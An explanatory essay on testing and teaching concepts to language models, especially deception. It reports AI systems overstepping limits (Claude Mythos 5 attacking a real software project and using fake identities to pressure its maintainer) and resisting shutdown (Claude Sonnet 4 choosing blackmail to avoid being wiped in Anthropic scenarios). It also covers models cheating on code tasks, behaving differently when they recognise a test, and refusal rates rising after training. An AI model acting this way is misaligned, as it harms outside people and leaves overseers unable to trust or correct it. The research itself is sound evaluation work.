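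The human figure could be too low. For about 19% of the grids that people got right, their rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw pictures while the models received numbers, so people could not have based an unintended rule on the numeric colour codes.

A model may state a rule other than the one it used. Beger and colleagues compared the stated rules with the grids the models produced and found that they matched in over 90% of the cases examined. The rules are therefore useful evidence, though a model could still produce a grid by one method and describe another that gives the same result.

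When the models received pictures, the comparison revealed false failures instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 5.8%. For o3, the figures were 40.0% and 29.2%. The models often misread the size of the grid, so they could grasp the rule and still get the answer wrong.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids for each puzzle. The best openly available model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. Every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

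If Qwen's errors were independent, it would get all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles. A figure anywhere near 24% means that its errors cluster, as they would if it had worked out some rules and missed others, so the result is weaker evidence of fragile rules than it seems. The concepts also differed greatly in difficulty, with Qwen scoring 83% on puzzles about the centre of a grid and 33% on those about counting.

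### Judging other people's definitions

A model that can recite definitions should also be able to recognise a faulty one. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) tested this with 4,618 definitions from an international standard. A program falsified each one by deleting a phrase or swapping words for related ones. For example, it removed "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter, a setting that controls a network's structure and training.

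Ejaz and colleagues found that all five models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were better at rejecting false definitions than at accepting true ones. The team had expected the models to accept correct definitions and miss the subtle changes in false ones. Most of the models looked for faults and sometimes invented them. Opus 4.6 was too lenient, often noticing a problem and accepting the definition anyway.

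A model that rejects every definition would catch all the false ones, so a high score on false definitions alone means little. Tests that only measure refusals of harmful requests have the same problem. Some of the falsified definitions also read oddly, such as one that changes "a domain of knowledge" to "a domain of aspects", and a reader could reject that without knowing which term was being defined.

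The rejections of true definitions are hard to interpret too. The published prompt has a slot for the definition but no separate one for the term. If the term was missing, a model could not tell whether "variable used to define the structure of a neural network" was a good definition. Even with the term, a model might reject the standard's wording because other glossaries define the term differently. The study is good evidence that these models mark definitions unreliably in this format, but much weaker evidence that they don't understand the terms.

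### Recognising and acting

A model can also apply a concept correctly when asked about it and then fail to act on it. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, looked for this gap in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations and decided what a good reply to each should include. When a model's reply met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step for connecting the user with help in 35.3% of cases. In a sample of 200 such conversations, the model still suggested some route to human help in 94.5%.

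To learn more about the omissions, Rein and colleagues showed models their own reply beside a clinician's, without saying who wrote which, and asked which was the better one to send. Separately, they told the model about a criterion its own reply had failed and asked which reply met it. Weighted by the importance of each criterion, the failures of 21 models divided as follows:

| Result | Share of failures |
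|---|---|
| Could identify the reply that met the criterion, but didn't prefer it | 85.0% |
| Preferred the reply that met the criterion | 11.0% |
| Couldn't tell which reply met the criterion | 4.1% |

Models therefore recognised a better reply than the one they had given in only about a ninth of the failures. They rarely misunderstood the criterion. Mostly, they disagreed with the clinicians about which reply was better, and often argued that leaving the step out was right.

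Part of that disagreement concerned style. Models chose the alternative 10.4% of the time when it came from a clinician and 34.0% of the time when it came from another model. It is also unclear whose standard is right, because clinicians in a separate exercise barely agreed with one another about which replies they would send.

A security test provides a clearer case of a model acting against its own verdict. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the attack did not succeed. The UK government's AI Security Institute published an analysis of the incident on 23 October (AISI, 2026).

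The institute later replayed the scenario, as described in *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026). Researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead with the attack would be harmful. When asked, it often said yes. Yet when they changed the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked as often as before.

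A model that calls the attack harmful has classified it correctly, so a missing concept of harm is a poor explanation for what it did. A mistaken belief about the facts is a better explanation, because the model often reasoned that its target was simulated. Someone who fires a real gun thinking it is a toy doesn't lack the concept of harm. But Mythos 5 had evidence that the target was real, and it never made the opposite mistake of concluding that a simulated target was real. The institute calls this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards a conclusion that lets the model continue its task.

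This is one incident, and models differ. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. But the incident shows that a model can give the right verdict and then do the opposite, which a tester who asks only for verdicts would miss.

### Several demands on the deception lesson

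The invented company could start by asking its model to define deception, which is the easiest task to do from memory. Writing a deceptive story of any kind is not much harder, since a stock story in which someone secretly lies to a trusting victim counts as deceptive under all four rules.

It is better to ask for a story in which someone tries to deceive another person, every statement is true and nobody ends up mistaken. Mary's attempt to mislead John when he already knows about her date would qualify under the intention rule. A model that uses the outcome rule would treat the request as impossible.

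The tester can also distinguish the rules by asking the model to change one sentence so that Steffi's honest mistake about the philosophy talk becomes deception. A model with the intention rule could rewrite it so that she knows about the talk and wants Paul to miss it. A model with the false-statement or outcome rule should reply that the story already involves deception, and one with the cue-word rule might just add "secretly". Asking the model to judge its own stories would reveal little, because a model that follows any of the four rules consistently will judge them correct.

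If a model's definition of a concept conflicts with its verdicts on cases, the verdicts matter more, because a concept here means a rule for sorting cases. A model that correctly sorts every case as deceptive or not but defines deception badly still has the concept, just as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar.

None of these demands shows whether the model itself will deceive anyone. Suppose the company uses it to answer customers, and one asks whether a phone is waterproof. The model has information that the phone isn't, but replies that lots of people take theirs to the beach. The tester can describe this exchange in a new conversation, with a human seller in place of the model, and ask whether the seller deceived the customer.

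If the model says no, it probably has the wrong rule about true statements, and more stories like Mary's might help. If it says yes, it may not have applied the concept to its own reply, or it may have done so and misled the customer anyway. The tester can then repeat the original conversation and have the model judge its draft before sending it. A model that calls the draft deceptive and rewrites it only needed the reminder. If it calls the draft deceptive but sends it unchanged, teaching it more about what deception is probably won't help.

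## Testing concepts that a model was deliberately taught

Developers who teach a model a concept themselves know what training material they used, so they can choose test cases that range from very similar to very different from that material and see where the model starts to fail. Someone testing a finished model rarely knows which training material produced its behaviour.

Test cases can differ from the training examples by varying degrees. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a January 2026 post, illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise forks. After a lesson on forks with three and five tines, a fork with four is new but lies between familiar examples, and one with six lies just outside them. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a transparent table is new in several ways. If a lesson on deception covers lies told to one person and to large crowds, a lie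 told to four people is an easy test. A family that leaves its lights on to fool burglars is much further from the lesson, because nobody says anything.

### Training on part of a checklist

Researchers can control how far a test is from what the model was taught by teaching part of a capability checklist and testing the rest. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, did this with the CheckList tests for three tasks: judging sentiment, spotting duplicate questions and answering questions about a text. They trained BERT on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and checklist items. In some runs they left one kind of case, one whole ability (such as negation) or one of the three types of test out of the mixture, then tested the model on what was missing.

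Their score combines the share of the checklist that a model passes, p, with its accuracy on ordinary data, a:

score = 2pa / (p + a).

A low value of either one pulls the score down. These are the results for the basic version of the mixed training:

| Task | No checklist training | Kinds of case in the lesson | New kind of case | New ability | New type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 73 | 94 | 90 | 80 | 72 |
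| Duplicate questions | 75 | 94 | 79 | 76 | 75 |
| Reading | 68 | 90 | 68 | 64 | 63 |

A tester who used only the kinds of case in the lesson would have reported gains of about 20 points on every task. On new abilities, scores rose by 7 points for sentiment and 1 for duplicate questions, and fell by 4 for reading.

Closely related lessons helped most. Reading-comprehension models usually improved on possessive pronouns if the lesson included other tests of what a word refers to, but rarely if it included none. Lessons did harm when they taught a pattern that looked like the tested one but had the opposite answer. For example, swapping the names preserves the meaning of "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" but changes the meaning of "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" Models that had practised only one of these patterns tended to give its answer to the other, and they did worse on that other pattern than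 models that had practised neither.

Training on the checklist without ordinary data sometimes made models much worse at ordinary examples. One reading model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 84.6% to 3.8%, although its scores imply that it still passed about 90% of the checklist. Some reading models trained this way answered with the first word of the text or a full stop. A sentiment model trained only on invariance and directional tests labelled 95% of ordinary film reviews negative, although only 47% were. It had learned to give a constant answer, which is enough to pass any invariance test.

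In an earlier experiment on hate speech, the same researchers trained BERT on parts of HateCheck (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022, *Checking HateCheck*). It improved on rows and groups of people left out of the training, but not on whole classes of rows that were left out, and it got worse at classifying ordinary tweets. The training also introduced a new shortcut. The only HateCheck sentences with spaces between the letters are hateful, and after the training one model was almost certain that a harmless tweet asking for a scholarship was hateful, apparently because it was also typed with spaces between the letters.

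### Blackmail, sabotage and ethical advice

Anthropic has run larger experiments of this kind on its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used three sets of fictional scenarios in which a model can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In one blackmail scenario, the model's assigned goal is to serve American interests. It learns from company emails that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it, with his bosses' approval, and that he is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose the affair or accept being wiped.

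Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over the three sets. It could not have memorised the blackmail scenario, because its initial training came before Anthropic published it. Kutasov and colleagues then gave copies of the model different lessons:

| Lesson | Size in tokens (pieces of words) | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
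| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the first two lessons, the model always turns down the unethical option. To get the ethical reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its answers, such as to oppose deception and admit uncertainty, and deleted those instructions before training. The large difference in results therefore came from how the model explained its decisions.

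The advice lesson is further from the test. The user has the dilemma, and the model only talks. In one conversation, a security specialist for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. This lesson matched a scenario set 28 times its size. (The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* says that it reduced misconduct to zero, but the detailed results imply about 1%.)

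The comparison does not show how much of this success came from using advice. Claude had also rewritten each piece of advice with the relevant part of its constitution in view. Without that rewriting, misconduct was 19%, barely better than with no lesson. The scenario sets weren't rewritten this way, so better answers may explain much of the advantage.

The advice-trained model also did best overall on a broader assessment by automated investigators. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios.

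Training on material similar to the test made the blackmail score less informative, because a model could pass by learning to avoid blackmail in stories about office emails without learning anything that would restrain it in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it hides misconduct without reducing it much in general.

They attribute the original misconduct mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas the test scenarios require the model to use tools. In a separate experiment, they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of the chats. Although the model never needed the tools in these chats, its behaviour in the test scenarios improved faster.

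### Reciting the constitution and following it

Kutasov and colleagues also taught models the constitution itself, by training them on documents that discuss it and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

A model might learn to recite the constitution without following it. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues took models trained on different sets of documents and gave them factual questions about the constitution, open-ended questions about values, and the blackmail scenarios. Models that did better on the factual questions also did better on the other two tests, and Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models had partly absorbed the content.

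The correlation is weaker evidence than the fall in blackmail. Some models had studied far more text than others, which could have improved both memory and behaviour without one depending on the other. Kutasov and colleagues also report that further training improved factual recall without improving scores on the open-ended questions. The fall in blackmail is harder to explain as recitation, because the constitution doesn't mention the blackmail scenarios.

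Models still answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, and after lessons that included good answers in the first person. Kutasov and colleagues take it as a sign that the models don't fully identify with the character they have learned about. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research when its instructions gave it a name other than Claude. A model could learn a true fact about how Claude behaves and fail to apply it to itself, so a tester should ask both ways.

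Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a limited set of situations and can't rule out that it would do harm in others. Most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models, and they don't fully understand why some of the lessons worked. They also don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating.

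### From health advice to computer code

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a June 2026 OpenAI paper by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, tests whether rewarding good behaviour in some settings improves it in others. A language model wrote conversations designed to bring out 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 areas, such as health, law and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning, a form of training in which better answers earn higher rewards. A comparison model had the same amount of training without them.

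| Content of the 5% | Tests | Better than the comparison model | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in all areas | 53 independently written tests | 44 | 30 | 3 |
| Health conversations only | 19 tests outside health | 17 | 14 | 1 |

The health-only result is more striking because the lesson and tests have so little in common on the surface. The largest gain that Jagadeesh and colleagues single out was on programming tasks that can't be solved honestly, where the score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, which is still low. They also ran the reverse experiment, leaving out health and science, and the model improved on health tests.

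To check whether the conversations alone were responsible, another model was trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model with trait rewards improved on seven. This control makes the result much stronger evidence about the effect of the trait rewards than a before-and-after comparison would be.

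Part of the improvement could still come from caution. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the tests of safe and honest behaviour, while the comparison model refused 13.2%. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions neither model had refused, the trait-trained model did better on 19 of 20 tests.

The study can't show which concept the model learned, because it taught 15 traits together. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that tests of deception and cheating may depend on the same tendency to be honest as their truthfulness lessons, which would explain why the lessons carried over so widely. To find out whether a model has grasped deception, a tester would need to teach that concept separately.

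### Teaching one value at a time

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) compiled 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as avoiding needless questions and being considerate to third parties. They then trained separate copies of four openly available models on 49 of these values, one value per copy, using two training methods.

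The tests were 11,188 scenarios that force a choice between two values. In one, a gardener demands a definite answer about whether to prune her roses now, and the model can be decisive or careful but not fully both. If old and new are a model's scores for following a value before and after training, on a scale from 0 to 1, the shift is

(new − old) / (1 − old) if the score rises, and (new − old) / old if it falls.

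A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the remaining gap, so the shift is 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

Training moved models towards the value in the lesson by 26–42% on average, depending on the model and method. Other values moved less, but not negligibly. In one set of Qwen-3-8B models, the average shift was 0.33 for the value in the lesson and 0.18, up or down, for the rest. In the worst side effect, a shift of −0.79, a lesson removed about four-fifths of the model's support for another value.

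OpenAI's results look much more encouraging, but the two studies tested different things. OpenAI taught a mixture of good traits and mostly checked whether behaviour improved in general. Liu and colleagues taught a single value and tested it in conflict with others, which naturally exposes drawbacks. For one of their training methods, the instructions for writing the examples also told a model to put the value above everything else, so the side effects may be larger than ordinary teaching would produce.

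The side effects were similar across the eight combinations of model and method, with an average correlation of 0.76. Comparing the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether teaching one would affect the other (a correlation of 0.05). Comparing the models' internal activations predicted this much better (0.45). Testers therefore can't rely on descriptions to judge how far a test is from the lesson, since teaching one value may shift another that seems unrelated and leave a similar-sounding one unchanged.

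One weakness is that the same language model, Qwen-3.6-27B, wrote or labelled the training examples, wrote the test scenarios and judged the answers. If it misunderstood a value, it could have put the same mistake into both the training examples and the test, and the copies that learned the mistake would have scored well.

### Models that recognise a test

Teaching can also give a model information about tests in general. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), frontier models can distinguish records of tests from records of real use at rates well above chance when asked. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that this ability grows with model size and calls it the blind spot of any behavioural instrument. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between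 tests and real use in every model it examined. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of models' ability to recognise tests, points out that recognising a test can bias the result in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is checking, or badly because it thinks it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, possibly in part because it thought the project was simulated and the attack would have no consequences.

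It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In one experiment, adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. In another, with openly available reasoning models, similar changes had at most small effects on their answers. A model that doesn't mention being tested may still suspect it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes evidence that what a model learns about evaluations in training may make it behave more safely even if it never mentions them.

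A model's knowledge that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of conduct than for tests of judgement. Knowing that a question is a test doesn't tell the model whether Mary deceived John. But a model that would mislead a real customer may act honestly when it knows the customer is invented, and so pass a test it should fail.

Using data from real conversations partly addresses the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. Sixteen of OpenAI's 53 tests used such data, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of them. The average gain was 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37 tests. Some of this difference could be due to the model recognising tests, but it could also be due to differences in what the tests measure. The gain on real conversations is good evidence that the improvement was not confined to artificial tests.

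### Setting tests aside before the lesson

It is much easier to keep a test separate from a lesson if the developers choose both before any training begins. The invented company could divide its material on deception like this:

| Set | Stories | What a poor score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson | Lies, honest mistakes, misleading true remarks, failed attempts, surprise parties | The model hasn't learned the examples |
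| Near test | New stories of the same kinds by other writers | It memorised the stories or learned the first writers' habits |
| Middle test | A family leave their lights on to fool burglars; another family forget to switch theirs off | Its rule covers only words |
| Far test | Lena's truthful and untruthful reports of what Steffi told Paul | It reacts to any lie in the story |
| Conduct test | A customer asks the model whether a phone is waterproof | It doesn't apply the concept to its own replies, or it ignores its own verdict |

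The company should set aside whole kinds of case for the test, because Luz de Araujo and Roth's models did much better on cases that resembled the lesson. It should also keep similar cases with opposite answers together, either all in the lesson or all in the test. If the lesson contained Lena's truthful reports but not her untruthful ones, the model might learn that anyone who reports a conversation is honest.

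The lesson has to include some failed attempts at deception. The company chose whether to count them as deception, and a model can't work out that choice from successful deceptions and honest stories. Holding back every failed attempt would test whether the model had guessed the company's preference. The lights are a fairer test because the intention rule already covers them.

Different people, or at least different language models, should write the lesson and the tests, so that one writer's habits or misunderstandings don't appear in both. The company should also run the tests on the model before the lesson. A large language model probably already knows a lot about deception, and if it scores 90% before the lesson and 92% afterwards, the lesson has taught it very little. As a further check, modelled on OpenAI's control, the company could have a second copy of the model study the same stories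 but practise a different task, such as summarising them.

Even if none of a test's stories enter the training data, the test can lose value when it is used to choose among many versions of a lesson. Suppose the company tries 20 versions, and each leaves the model with a true error rate of 10%. If the versions err independently, the best one will typically show an error rate of about 6% on 200 stories. If the company reported that rate, it would be mistaking luck for progress. Kutasov and colleagues also compared many lessons on the same scenarios, so the lowest error rates they reported may be slightly too low, although luck can't explain a fall from 22% to about 1%.

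The company therefore needs one group of tests for choosing between lessons and another that it keeps private until it has chosen. It should write down the pass mark before looking at any results. If the chosen model fails and the company uses the private test stories to improve the lesson, those stories become teaching material, and the next version must be tested on new ones.
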